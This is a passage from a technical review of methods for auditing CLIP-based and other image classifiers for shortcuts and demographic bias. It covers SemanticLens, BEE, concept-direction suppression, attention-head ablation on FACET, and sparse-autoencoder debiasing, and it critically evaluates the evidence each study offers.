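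The finding that this probe depends on redness therefore passes an *input test*. The paper's claim that it depends on red *backgrounds* has weaker support and counts as *seen in the data*. The SemanticLens study found no melanomas among the ISIC 2019 test images with red skin, so red skin predicted the label in that sample.

### The earlier audit with SemanticLens

SemanticLens describes the neurons of other networks the way the later study names features, but it first crops each image to the relevant part. A user can then type "watermark" and find the neurons whose images match. SemanticLens estimates how much a neuron contributes to an answer using a method related to the backward-propagation method behind BiLRP. According to Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the SemanticLens study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

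In a conventional ImageNet classifier, the search found a neuron for dark-skinned people that contributed to the class "steel drum". This is a demographic concept, but the researchers didn't test its effect, so the finding is *named only*. They did test the class "ox", for which the classifier used neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, by generating images that contained these cues but no ox. The classifier's "ox" score easily distinguished images with only one cue from images of real oxen, with a separability above 0.98. With all three cues together, separability fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five answers for more than half of the images. Testing one cue at a time would have missed most of this effect.

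The melanoma audit examined VGG-16, another conventional classifier, trained on ISIC 2019. The researchers compared its neurons with a list of valid signs, based on a dermatologists' checklist, and a list of spurious ones. They found neurons for red skin and blue band-aids that counted towards "other", and neurons for rulers that counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

They then tried two repairs. First, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer, all with spurious labels. Second, they removed training images with these artefacts and retrained the network with artefacts pasted at random onto the remaining images, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the label. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean test images, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

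When the researchers added artefacts to the test images, removing neurons reduced the classifier's sensitivity to them only slightly, while retraining reduced it much more. The most likely reason is that other neurons also carried information about the artefacts. If so, an internal test that removes the labelled neurons can greatly understate how much a model relies on a cue.

The paper reports that adding red to the images still reduced the pruned classifier's accuracy on *non-melanoma* images by over 20%. Red skin counted as evidence for that class, so adding red should have increased accuracy, as it did for the WhyLesion-CLIP probe. The paper may have named the wrong class. Otherwise, the red overlay, which covered the whole image at 30% opacity, must have affected the classifier differently from red skin.

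### Retraining with noise along the red direction

In the later study, Dreyer and colleagues repaired the WhyLesion-CLIP probe by retraining it, this time without editing any images. They first used the stronger red feature to estimate a "red" direction in the embeddings:

u = average embedding of very red images − average embedding of less red images

Both averages used only non-melanoma images. "Very red" meant an activation above 2.5 and "less red" meant one below 1.0. The researchers then moved each training embedding a random distance along u, up to a quarter of its length in either direction, and trained a new probe on the moved embeddings.

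This works because a linear probe's score is w · x plus a constant, where w is the probe's weights. If w · u is 4, the noise moves the score by up to 1 in either direction and causes errors in training. The new probe can avoid these errors by making w · u smaller, which means relying less on redness.

After the repair, adding red to the test images lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the original probe. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the improvement is too large to be chance. Stronger noise reduced the effect of the red edit further. Both red features contributed less to the new probe's answers, and the stronger one now counted as evidence *for* melanoma. This last change would be an improvement if it reflects red lesions, but the study doesn't show that it does.

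The finding about redness therefore reaches *repair*, at least for artificially reddened images. A control that adds the same amount of noise along an unrelated direction would strengthen the finding, because noise in any direction might make a probe more stable.

The direction u may also encode more than colour. If the very red non-melanoma images contain more blood-vessel growths, or come from particular clinics, u will partly encode those differences. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* describes an audit of more than 70,000 ISIC images with another image-text model, MONET. The audit found that the links between concepts and benign or malignant labels differ between the collection's sources. The published excerpts don't show whether redness is one of those concepts. A more direct test of the repair would use unedited photos of melanomas on red skin, which the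 SemanticLens test set lacked.

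## Finding shortcuts without bias labels in classifiers trained on CLIP features

Dreyer and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and a lot of manual review to search for failures in CLIP. A linear probe takes less work to audit because its weights are vectors in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so an auditor can compare them directly with words.

A method like this is useful when nobody has labelled the cue. An auditor could study the probe's mistakes instead, but that helps only if the shortcut fails on some of the test images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and probably none of the peafowl photos, for example, includes a firefighter. If a probe treats firefighters as evidence of a fire truck, its validation errors won't reveal it.

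### Reading a classifier's weights with BEE

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for shortcuts in the weights themselves. Their method, BEE, has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings. Each class has a weight vector that starts out as the text embedding of the class name, so the untrained classifier is simply zero-shot CLIP. Training then moves the weights towards whatever predicts the labels.
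2. Caption the training images with another model and extract short phrases from the captions.
3. Remove the words that belong to a class. A language model turns "bird in a bamboo forest" into "bamboo forest", and WordNet, a database of word relations, catches names more general or more specific than the class. For ImageNet the researchers used WordNet alone, which left 368,170 phrases.
4. Score every remaining phrase for every class.
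5. Rank each class's phrases and cut the list where the scores stop falling steeply.

The score for class k and a phrase with text embedding c is

s(k, c) = wₖ · c − minⱼ (wⱼ · c)

where wₖ is the trained weight vector of class k and the minimum runs over all classes.

Suppose there are two classes, "fire truck" and "minivan", and the phrase "firefighter" has the embedding (0, 1). The weights start at (0.8, 0.6) for fire trucks and (1, 0) for minivans, and training moves them to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, −0.28). The score for "firefighter" and "fire truck" is then 0.8 − (−0.28) = 1.08, but the starting weights already give 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The score depends on the final weights, not on how far training moved them, so a high score can reflect an association that CLIP had before anyone trained the classifier.

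Subtracting the minimum similarity causes another problem when there are many classes. With two classes, the score measures how much more the phrase resembles one than the other, but with a thousand, it compares the class only with the one that resembles the phrase least. A phrase can therefore rank high for several classes, as "crochet squares" does for both "crossword" and "doormat". The project's web page, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, gives a formula that subtracts the largest similarity to any other class, which would prevent this, but the paper's algorithm uses the minimum.

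Some of the phrases BEE finds for ImageNet look like shortcuts, such as firefighters for "fire truck" and rows of American flags for "bald eagle". Others name objects similar to the class, such as marker pens for "ballpoint pen" and kettles for "coffeemaker". Filtering with WordNet doesn't remove "osprey" from the list for "bald eagle", because an osprey is neither a kind of bald eagle nor a broader category that includes one. Most of these associations are new, according to Păduraru and colleagues, but nearly all are *named only*.

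### Adding firefighters to pictures of peafowl

The researchers tested three of the ImageNet concepts using images generated with FLUX.1-dev. For each concept, they made 1,000 images of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same kind of animal with the concept, and checked by hand that the images matched the prompts. The arrows below show how the probe's predictions changed when the concept was present.

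| Animal | Added concept | Correct answers (%) | Expected wrong answer | Gave that answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 → 5.3 | Fire truck | 0 → 93.4 |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5 → 0.9 | Crossword | 0 → 36.6 |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 → 10.6 | American lobster | 0 → 37.2 |

The peafowl result is the most convincing. A firefighter doesn't look like a fire truck, and a merely confusing picture wouldn't produce that one answer 93% of the time.

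Shrimp look like small lobsters, though, and ImageNet has no class for shrimp, so "American lobster" may be the closest available label for something that is in the picture. Another 52% of the images with shrimp got neither the dog's label nor the lobster's. ImageNet has classes for dishes and tableware, so some of those labels may have described the food correctly.

The size of the effect also depends on the images. In 20 ChatGPT-4o images of a peafowl with a firefighter, the probe classified half correctly and labelled the rest "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues report the same result for news photos but don't say how many they used. They didn't test images with someone other than a firefighter, which would show how much the probe's accuracy drops when any second subject is added.

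All three findings pass an *input test*, and the researchers present all three as new. Nobody tried to repair them.

### Whether the shortcuts carry over to other models

Păduraru and colleagues call the tested model a fine-tuned CLIP, but their appendix describes it as a linear probe, so training on ImageNet changed only its last layer. To see whether other models share the shortcuts, they ran the peafowl and Bernese mountain dog images through more than 100 publicly available ImageNet classifiers.

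Nearly all of these models recognised every peafowl that appeared alone. When firemen were also in the picture, accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 99.7%. Some architectures come with two sets of ImageNet weights, the second trained with a newer recipe. The table shows accuracy on peafowl with firemen for four of these architectures.

| Architecture | Older weights (%) | Newer weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
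| ResNet-50 | 30.1 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 42.6 | 84.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 83.9 |
| RegNetX-32GF | 66.1 | 97.4 |

The newer weights were less affected than the older ones for every architecture that has both. The paper's main text shows ten models and uses the older weights wherever there was a choice, which makes the carry-over look more uniform than it is.

Because models unrelated to CLIP also lost accuracy, Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts come more from ImageNet than from CLIP. That's plausible, since firefighters and fire trucks often appear together in ImageNet photos. But the two models in each row of the table have the same architecture and dataset, yet differ by up to 50 points, so the data alone don't determine how much a model relies on the cue. The appendix also gives only these models' accuracy, not how often they answered "fire truck", so some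 of the errors may be unrelated to the shortcut.

The paper also claims that the shortcuts persist when training changes the whole network. The appendix includes results for six of the image encoders both with a linear classifier on top and after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on peafowl with firemen for four of the six, but lower accuracy on dogs with shrimp for five. The effects persist in some of these models, but full fine-tuning doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken them.

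### Penalising the listed phrases

On Waterbirds, BEE recovered the known shortcut. It listed "forest floor" and "bamboo forest" for landbirds, and "swimming in the water" and "boat" for waterbirds.

To test a repair, the researchers removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set, so that the background always matched the type of bird. They then added a penalty that grows as the classes' weight vectors differ more in their similarity to a listed phrase. A phrase such as "forest" can't favour either class if it is equally similar to both vectors. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they penalised random phrases that had passed the same filter. This finding reaches *repair*, but the shortcut was already known.

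On CelebA, BEE's list for dark hair includes "man", "actor" and "hat", so an auditor would probably conclude that the classifier uses gender. But applying the same penalty to the listed phrases raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%, which is within the variation between runs. The penalty may have been too weak, or the word "man" may not capture what the classifier relies on.

### Finding directions from a classifier's mistakes

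Vitry and colleagues' 2026 method needs no text encoder, so it also works on conventional image classifiers. They tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 on CelebA. Neither uses CLIP, so the results are not direct evidence about CLIP probes, but they bear on what an audit can conclude from a direction that turns out to matter.

Vitry and colleagues start with held-out images and their class labels. For each class, they cut patches out of the images that the classifier assigns to it and record the activations just before the final layer, which are never negative. They then approximate each patch's activations (a) as a weighted sum of ten vectors:

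a ≈ Σ uₖvₖ, with every uₖ and every entry of vₖ at least zero

Each vector vₖ is a candidate concept, and the patches with the largest weight uₖ show a person what it might represent.

To rank the candidates, they take the images the classifier gets wrong. For each one, they compute which change to the activations would most quickly make the right answer more likely, take one large step in that direction, and decompose the result again. A concept's score for the class "waterbird" is the average of two rates:

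- how much more often the concept is active after the step than before, among waterbirds the classifier missed
- how much less often it is active after the step, among landbirds it mistook for waterbirds

Suppose the classifier missed 50 waterbirds, and a "sea" concept is active in 5 of them before the step and 40 after, so the fraction rises by 0.7. Among 40 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the concept is active in 36 before and 12 after, a fall of 0.6. The score is 0.65. A "beak" concept goes from 45 to 48 images in the first group and from 8 to 4 in the second. It scores only 0.08, because most of the missed waterbirds already had visible beaks.

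The method is more like BEE than it seems. A ResNet's final layer is linear, so with two classes the step has the same direction for every missed waterbird and the opposite direction for every false alarm. The step effectively identifies which concepts the classifier's weights favour. The mistakes then narrow these down to concepts that are absent from the missed waterbirds and present in the false alarms. A classifier that makes few mistakes therefore leaves little to rank.

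Vitry and colleagues flag every concept that scores above 0.55. They chose this cutoff partly because outlines of the birds in Waterbirds showed that concepts above it were mostly background. The cutoff therefore relies on bias labels, even though the ranking doesn't. They kept the same settings on CelebA, so that experiment is closer to a real audit.

### Suppressing the flagged concepts

To classify a new image, the method decomposes its activations into concepts, subtracts the flagged concepts' share, rescales the remainder to the activations' original length, and passes it to the final layer. The network's weights don't change. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent over ten runs.

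| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| Flagged concepts suppressed | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| Same number of random concepts suppressed | 43.7 ± 8.5 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

On Waterbirds, the 17.9-point gain is far larger than random suppression achieves. The concepts show bamboo and other vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds, so suppressing them repairs a known shortcut.

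The CelebA gain of 10.4 points is harder to credit to the particular concepts, because the random results vary so much that the targeted result is less than half a standard deviation above their average. (The paper calls its ± values standard errors, but over ten runs a standard error of 17.9 is impossible for percentages, so they are presumably standard deviations.)

Both classifiers are still far from fixed. Sagawa and colleagues' training method, which uses group labels, reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, though the Waterbirds result comes from a larger network.

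Finding the right shortcut doesn't guarantee that suppressing it will fix the classifier either. On a set of coloured handwritten digits, the method identified colour as the shortcut, but suppressing it didn't consistently help and sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the colour concepts also carried information about the digits' shapes.

### Why "the model uses gender" would be the wrong finding

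The concepts flagged for the CelebA classifier don't support the conclusion that it uses gender. Their average correlation with annotated gender was 0.163, barely above the 0.124 for the other concepts. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.389 with the background. Someone auditing the CelebA classifier with gender labels might still report that it uses gender, because they would see that it recognises fewer than half of blond men as blond.

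The patches show several different things:

- long blond hair, which counts towards "blond"
- dark hair, foreheads and hairlines, which count against it
- lips and facial hair
- eyes, often with make-up
- dark or coloured backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.318 with being a man

Vitry and colleagues argue that gender is spread across a face, with hair length and make-up each carrying part of the information, so a method that works on small patches can't represent it as one direction. The correlations may also be too low because they reflect only whether a concept is active, not how strongly. A lip concept that is active in almost every face would correlate weakly with gender even if it were much more active on lips with lipstick.

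But the classifier may also rely on hair length itself, because short hair covers fewer pixels and so shows less blond. In that case it would also fail on blond women with short hair, so comparing its accuracy on them and on blond men with long hair would help separate the two explanations.

The gain for blond men might come from the classifier predicting "blond" more readily, rather than from removing a bias. Suppressing the flagged concepts also raised accuracy on all blond people, from 81.3% to 86.4%. Men make up at most about an eighth of that class in the test set, so their improvement can account for only about 1.3 of those 5.1 points. The classifier must also have recognised more blond women, while its overall accuracy fell slightly, as one would expect if it predicted "blond" more readily. Suppressing the dark-hair concept could have that effect, since dark hair is good evidence that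 someone isn't blond. Lowering the original classifier's threshold for "blond" until its overall accuracy fell by the same amount would show how much of the gain this explains.

As a set, the flagged directions therefore reach *repair* only weakly. The individual cues are new descriptions of this benchmark's shortcut, but they remain *named only* because the researchers suppressed them together. The claim that the classifier uses gender is *seen in the data*, since gender predicts hair colour in the portraits.

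An audit report could safely state that the classifier misses most blond men, and that suppressing a group of concepts related to hair, faces and backgrounds reduces those errors. If the report named gender as the shortcut instead, whoever repairs the model might try to balance men and women in the training data. But if the classifier actually relies on short hair, it could still miss short-haired blond women as often as before, and a follow-up audit that compared only men with women might not reveal this.

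## Gender and age in CLIP's occupation predictions

Part of the gender bias in CLIP's occupation predictions seems to come from a few attention heads, and mostly from one. The CelebA audit, by contrast, couldn't tie its classifier's mistakes to a single direction for gender. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that contribute to this bias in a ViT-L/14 with 24 layers of 16 heads each, trained on LAION-2B.

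The photos came from FACET, a benchmark of pictures of people labelled by occupation, gender and age. The researchers dropped ten classes that describe temporary roles and attract wrong predictions, such as "patient", "student" and "backpacker". This left 42 occupations and 25,416 images. Zero-shot CLIP labelled 64.30% of the images correctly.

### Gaps between men and women

For each occupation, Yasser and colleagues tested whether the distribution of CLIP's labels differed across groups, correcting for the 42 tests they ran. They found significant gender disparities in 19 occupations and age disparities in 7. The gender tests compare only men and women because FACET has only 55 images of non-binary people in these occupations, with at most ten in any one.

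CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. It correctly labelled 13.4% of the women and 37.2% of the men. Among nurses, CLIP was less accurate for men, correctly labelling 44.9% of them compared with 83.1% of women. It labelled 20.1% of the male nurses as doctors.

A gap like this doesn't prove that CLIP relies on gender, since the photos of men and women may differ in other ways. CLIP labelled 22.1% of female laborers as farmers, against 9.6% of male ones, perhaps because more of the women were standing in fields. It also labelled 30.0% of female ballplayers as tennis players, possibly because of their clothes. Female doctors might wear scrubs more often than male doctors. Intervening on the model or the images can help separate these explanations.

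### Measuring the gap with Cramér's V

Yasser and colleagues measure the size of a disparity with Cramér's V. It starts from a table that counts how often each group received each label. If the groups had the same distribution of labels, the expected count E in a cell would be its row total times its column total, divided by the number of images N. With O for the observed count, G for the number of groups and K for the number of labels,

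χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (N × (min(G, K) − 1)) )

V is 0 when every group has the same distribution of labels and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For two genders, min(G, K) − 1 = 1, so V = √(χ²/N).

The percentages for doctors correspond to these counts:

| | Labelled doctor | Labelled nurse | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67 | 71 | 42 | 180 |
| Women | 24 | 140 | 15 | 179 |

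CLIP labelled 211 of the 359 doctors as nurses, so the expected number of women among them is 179 × 211 / 359 = 105.2. The observed number is 140, so this cell contributes (140 − 105.2)² / 105.2 = 11.5 to χ². The contributions of the six cells add up to 55.7, so V is √(55.7 / 359) = 0.39. The paper reports 0.399 because it keeps the other occupations separate.

V does not measure accuracy. A model that labeled every doctor a nurse would score 0, so a lower V is an improvement only if accuracy does not drop.

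### Two ways of finding the heads

The first method compares each head's output with text. The researchers wrote five phrases for each occupation and each demographic group, and averaged the embeddings of each set into a *prototype*. The prototype for women, for example, combines "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She". The researchers then averaged each head's contributions over all photos of one occupation and computed the cosine similarity between this average and each prototype.

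A head becomes a candidate if it passes two thresholds for at least one occupation. Its similarity to the closest demographic prototype must exceed its similarity to the next closest by a set amount, and its similarity to the occupation's prototype must exceed a set minimum. Both thresholds use absolute values. Suppose a head's average output for doctors has a similarity of 0.20 to "female", 0.12 to "male", 0.10 to "non-binary" and 0.05 to "doctor". With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.03, the head passes, because the demographic gap is 0.08 and the occupational similarity is 0.05.

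The paper describes candidates as heads that match a demographic prototype better than the occupational one, but these thresholds don't compare the two matches. Averaging over an occupation can also hide a gender head. If its output points one way for women and the opposite way for men, the outputs cancel out in an occupation with equal numbers of each.

The second method is TextSpan, which labels a head with the descriptions along which its output varies most. Yasser and colleagues added the 42 occupational and six demographic prototypes to its pool of 3,497 general descriptions, so the method chose among words for gender, colours and places. TextSpan uses differences between images, so a head's outputs for men and women don't cancel out. The researchers selected heads using the thresholds and used TextSpan to check the candidates.

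The thresholds selected four gender heads: L21H2 (layer 21, head 2), L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. TextSpan's labels for L23H4 include "A photo of a woman" and the prototype for men. Yeo and colleagues had already identified L23H4 as the main gender head in ViT-L, using a different method and different images. This agreement is stronger evidence that L23H4 is a gender head than either of the methods here provides alone.

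### Ablating four heads

The researchers tested the heads by mean-ablating them, using averages over all the evaluation images. They also ran a control matched by layer, ablating two random heads from layer 21, one from layer 22 and one from layer 23 in each run. Late layers have the largest direct effect on CLIP's output, so ablating four heads drawn from the whole network would probably do very little and make any late heads look important by comparison. The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten control runs.

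| | Accuracy (%) | Gender V |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Four random heads, same layers | 64.16 ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

V falls by only 5%, but this drop is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random runs. The accuracy gain of about 107 images is much less certain, at two standard deviations above the random average.

It isn't clear what the overall V measures. The paper describes it as an average over the occupations with significant disparities, but that can't give 0.381. The five highest values for single occupations are 0.450, 0.399, 0.298, 0.279 and 0.255, so the average of all 19 is at most 0.28. The overall V for age, 0.224, is also too high to be such an average. Perhaps the researchers pooled all the photos into one table. If so, even a perfect classifier would have a V above 0, because men and women in FACET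 don't have the same mix of jobs. Part of the 0.381 would then not be bias. The values for single occupations don't have this problem.

### Doctors and craftsmen

The effect was much larger for doctors than overall. The table shows V and the percentage of each group that CLIP labelled as doctors or nurses.

| Heads ablated | V | Men: doctor | Men: nurse | Women: doctor | Women: nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
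| None | 0.399 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 14.0 | 74.3 |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.8 |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 |

Ablating L23H4 alone lowered V by 0.162, which is 87% of the 0.187 reduction from ablating all four heads together. The heads' effects overlap, because the four separate changes add up to a larger reduction of 0.246. *Attention Pruning* (2025), a study of language models, criticises earlier work for scoring heads one at a time, which misses their combined effects. Here the overlap doesn't change which head matters most, and L22H14 evidently contributes nothing to the doctor result.

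With all four heads ablated, CLIP labelled 53 of the 179 female doctors correctly, up from 24, but it still labelled 99 as nurses, down from 140. Most of the women who lost the nurse label were labelled doctors instead, and about a dozen were given some other occupation. The gap between women and men in the nurse label fell by about half, from 38.8 percentage points to 18.6.

Results for the craftsman class were more mixed. Before ablation, CLIP labelled 38.6% of female craftsmen as sellers, compared with 14.2% of male craftsmen. Ablating the four heads lowered V from 0.279 to 0.220, again mostly because of L23H4. Accuracy rose from 31.6% to 41.1% for women but fell from 41.5% to 38.6% for men. FACET has 598 male craftsmen and 158 female ones, so CLIP recognised about 15 more women and 17 fewer men, and the total number of correct labels hardly changed.

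Accuracy improved in 11 of the 19 occupations with gender disparities, declined in 7 and stayed the same in one. It rose by 5.7 points for soldiers and fell by 5.4 points for nurses, the largest decline.

### Thresholds tuned on the results

Yasser and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations. For each one, they ablated the selected heads and measured V and accuracy. They kept the combination with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy, then reported V and accuracy on the same images.

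They acknowledge that this is circular and point to the random control as a safeguard. The control helps less than it seems to, because the random heads weren't chosen through a similar search. A fairer comparison would draw many random sets, keep the one with the lowest V, and see how much better the gender heads did. Many of the 2,400 combinations presumably select the same heads, so fewer than 2,400 random sets would be needed. Choosing the thresholds on half the photos and reporting results on the other half would be simpler.

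The accuracy gain is close to worthless as evidence because the search rule excluded every set of heads that lowered accuracy. The reduction in V is harder to dismiss. Ablating three heads chosen for *age*, including L23H4, lowered gender V by 0.015, nearly as much as ablating the four gender heads. The researchers attribute most of this drop to L23H4. They hadn't chosen the age heads for their effect on gender, so the tuning can't explain the drop.

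### Age

The same procedure mostly failed for age. It selected L21H5, L22H4 and L23H4, and ablating them lowered age V from 0.224 to 0.222. Ablating random heads from the same layers gave an average of 0.226. If the researchers tuned these thresholds in the same way, 0.002 was the largest reduction they could find.

Guards had the largest age disparity. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards, 69.1% of middle-aged ones and 44.8% of older ones. Ablating the three heads raised V from 0.238 to 0.247 and did not change accuracy for older guards. Ablating L23H4 alone raised V the most, by 0.015. However, the data include only 29 older guards, of whom CLIP recognised 13, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 28% to 62%. A different prediction for one or two guards would be enough to change V by this much.

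Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads age across many heads, or that their method is bad at finding age heads, which seems at least as likely. Averaging over an occupation could hide a head that responds to age, as it could for gender. The audit also covered only direct contributions from the last four layers, so it would have missed an earlier head that passes information about age to later ones. The audit shows that CLIP's accuracy differs by age for some occupations, and that these three heads are not the main reason.

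### Why ablation can change predictions without repairing them

The gender heads pass an internal test, since removing them changed CLIP's labels in the expected direction and removing random heads from the same layers did not. Passing this test doesn't mean that removing the heads repairs CLIP. For example, suppose CLIP chooses between "nurse" and "doctor" by adding up contributions, with a positive total meaning "nurse". A gender head adds 1 for women and −1 for men, and half the photos show women, so its average contribution is 0.

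| Photo of a woman | Rest of the network | Total before | Total after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | −0.4 | 0.6 (nurse) | −0.4 (doctor) |
| Nurse with a stethoscope | −0.2 | 0.8 (nurse) | −0.2 (doctor) |
| Doctor in scrubs | 0.3 | 1.3 (nurse) | 0.3 (nurse) |

Ablating the head changes two of the three labels, so the head influences CLIP's predictions. But accuracy stays at one out of three, because ablation corrects one label, makes a correct one wrong and leaves the third wrong.

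The second row probably describes what happened to the real nurses. Gender had helped CLIP identify female nurses when the rest of the photo was ambiguous. Without it, CLIP has to rely on other evidence, which never distinguished nurses from doctors well. Even among male doctors, it chose "nurse" slightly more often than "doctor". Yasser and colleagues don't report the nurse results separately for men and women, so we can't tell whether the loss was among women or whether male nurses gained anything.

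The third row corresponds to the female doctors whom CLIP still classifies as nurses. Some of the remaining gap may come from other heads or from real differences between the photos. The text may also contribute if the embedding of "nurse" is closer to images of women, because ablating image heads does not change the text embedding. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang et al. (2025) attribute debiased CLIP models' loss of performance to removing bias unevenly from image and text embeddings. Their method aligns the biases in the two before removing them.

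The average used in mean ablation can also skew the results. If most of the photos show men, a gender head's average output is closer to its output for men, so after ablation the model treats every photo a little more like a photo of a man. This would explain why the labels of male doctors barely changed. Yasser and colleagues similarly warn that neutralising a head can push predictions towards another gender and leave the model biased in a different direction. They present ablation as a way to diagnose bias and don't recommend it for removing bias.

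Removing a whole attention head may also remove information about faces or clothing that CLIP needs. In language models, *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas et al., 2025) found that removing individual neurons generally worked better against racial bias than removing whole heads. Whether a correction works can also depend on the model, and the FACET audit covers only one. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili et al., 2025) reports that methods for debiasing CLIP-type models reduce harm without eliminating it, and that the best method varies with the training data and the model's size.

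### Pruning heads with consistent labels

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) scored each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models by how well its TextSpan labels fit together. They then examined what the most consistent heads do, rather than looking for gender heads.

The researchers took five labels for each attention head and had ChatGPT name the property the labels share, such as "Animals" or "Locations". Three judges, including GPT-4o, decided whether each label fits that name. A head's score is the number of labels on which all three agreed, from 0 to 5. The researchers then switched off every head with a score of 5 by setting its attention weights to zero, and compared this with switching off the heads that scored 0 or 1.

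Removing the consistent heads usually reduced accuracy more than removing the low-scoring heads. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the consistent heads and to 65.4% without the low-scoring ones. This comparison is uneven because the model has ten consistent heads and only four low-scoring ones. However, the project page for *Pruning the Paradox* reports that the consistent heads still mattered more in further tests with equal numbers of heads.

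The researchers put 104 occupations into neutral prompts such as "A photo of [occupation]" and ranked the faces in FairFace by how well they matched each prompt. They measured bias with MaxSkew, which is how over-represented the most over-represented group is among the top 900 faces. A MaxSkew of 0 means no skew.

The table gives the skew of each intact model and the change after removing its consistent heads, with the largest drop in gender skew first.

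| Model and training data | Gender skew | Change | Race skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 43.02 | −3.85 | 61.92 | −6.33 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 34.70 | −2.47 | 59.28 | +0.47 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 40.19 | −1.98 | 64.61 | −9.06 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 43.55 | −0.44 | 59.21 | −2.49 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 21.35 | −0.38 | 49.20 | −0.88 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 41.24 | −0.13 | 61.75 | −1.28 |

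Gender skew fell in all six models, but by less than two points in four of them. Race skew fell in five models and rose slightly in the sixth, although the paper states that both fell in every model. MaxSkew is usually a logarithm, and the values here appear to be that logarithm multiplied by 100. If so, and if the reference is an even split, the largest improvement in gender skew means that the over-represented gender's share of the top faces fell from about 77% to 74%.

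The researchers also report that gender skew for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 4.05 to 1.22 on SocialCounterfactuals, a set of generated images. But this measure uses only the top four images for each prompt. A prompt that returns three men and one woman scores about 40, so an average of 4.05 could come from just one prompt in ten having that split.

Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads CLIP most needs for good performance are also the main source of its social bias. The accuracy tests support the claim about performance, but the claim about bias lacks a control, because the bias tables include no results for random or low-scoring heads. Damaging a model can by itself lower its skew, since a model that ranked faces at random would have almost none. The model with the largest drop in race skew, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100. The finding counts as an *internal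 test*, but a weaker one than the FACET audit's.

Both studies found that removing certain late heads weakens CLIP's links between gender and occupation, and the same head may be involved in both. In the LAION version of ViT-L/14, Madasu and colleagues removed 21 of the 64 heads in the last four layers, including L23H4, which they label "People". L23H4 is also one of the four gender heads from the FACET audit. Removing only the other 20 heads would show how much of the drop in gender skew depends on it. The other three gender heads from the audit are not among the 21. One of them, L22H14, which had no effect for doctors, has the label "Colors" and a middling score.

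They agree less on whether reducing bias lowers accuracy. Removing the 21 heads lowered this model's accuracy on Country-211, where the task is to identify the country where a photo was taken, from 26.4% to 16.4%, whereas ablating four heads didn't hurt occupation accuracy overall. But many of the 21 heads have labels such as "Locations", "Letters" and "Animals", and there is no obvious reason to remove those to reduce gender bias. The trade-off between performance and bias in *Pruning the Paradox* may therefore come largely from removing so many heads at once.

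## Sparse features for social attributes and the effect of switching them off

The features of a sparse autoencoder are smaller units than attention heads, so switching one off should do less damage. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeBiasLens, which uses such features to reduce gender, age and race bias in CLIP, and gender and age bias in two multimodal assistants. A comparison with a control supports the age and race results in CLIP, but not most of the gender result.

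### How DeBiasLens picks features and turns them down

The SAE takes the output of the last layer of CLIP's image encoder or text encoder, and an auditor can also use a separate SAE for each. An SAE has eight times as many features as that output has entries, and only about 20 features are active at a time.

For images, An and colleagues trained the SAE on 86,744 face photos from FairFace. For text, they used 12,454 captions from a set of photos of men and women. Training doesn't use gender, age or race labels, because the SAE only learns to reproduce CLIP's activations. But faces differ largely in these attributes, so an SAE with few active features should devote some of them to encoding these differences. What the features encode also depends on the choice of photos. After training on CelebA, one "female" feature also encoded hairstyle.

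The second step does need labels. For each group, such as women, the method keeps features that are active in at least 90% of that group's images, then discards any that also reach 90% in another group. It then picks the remaining feature with the highest average activation in the group.

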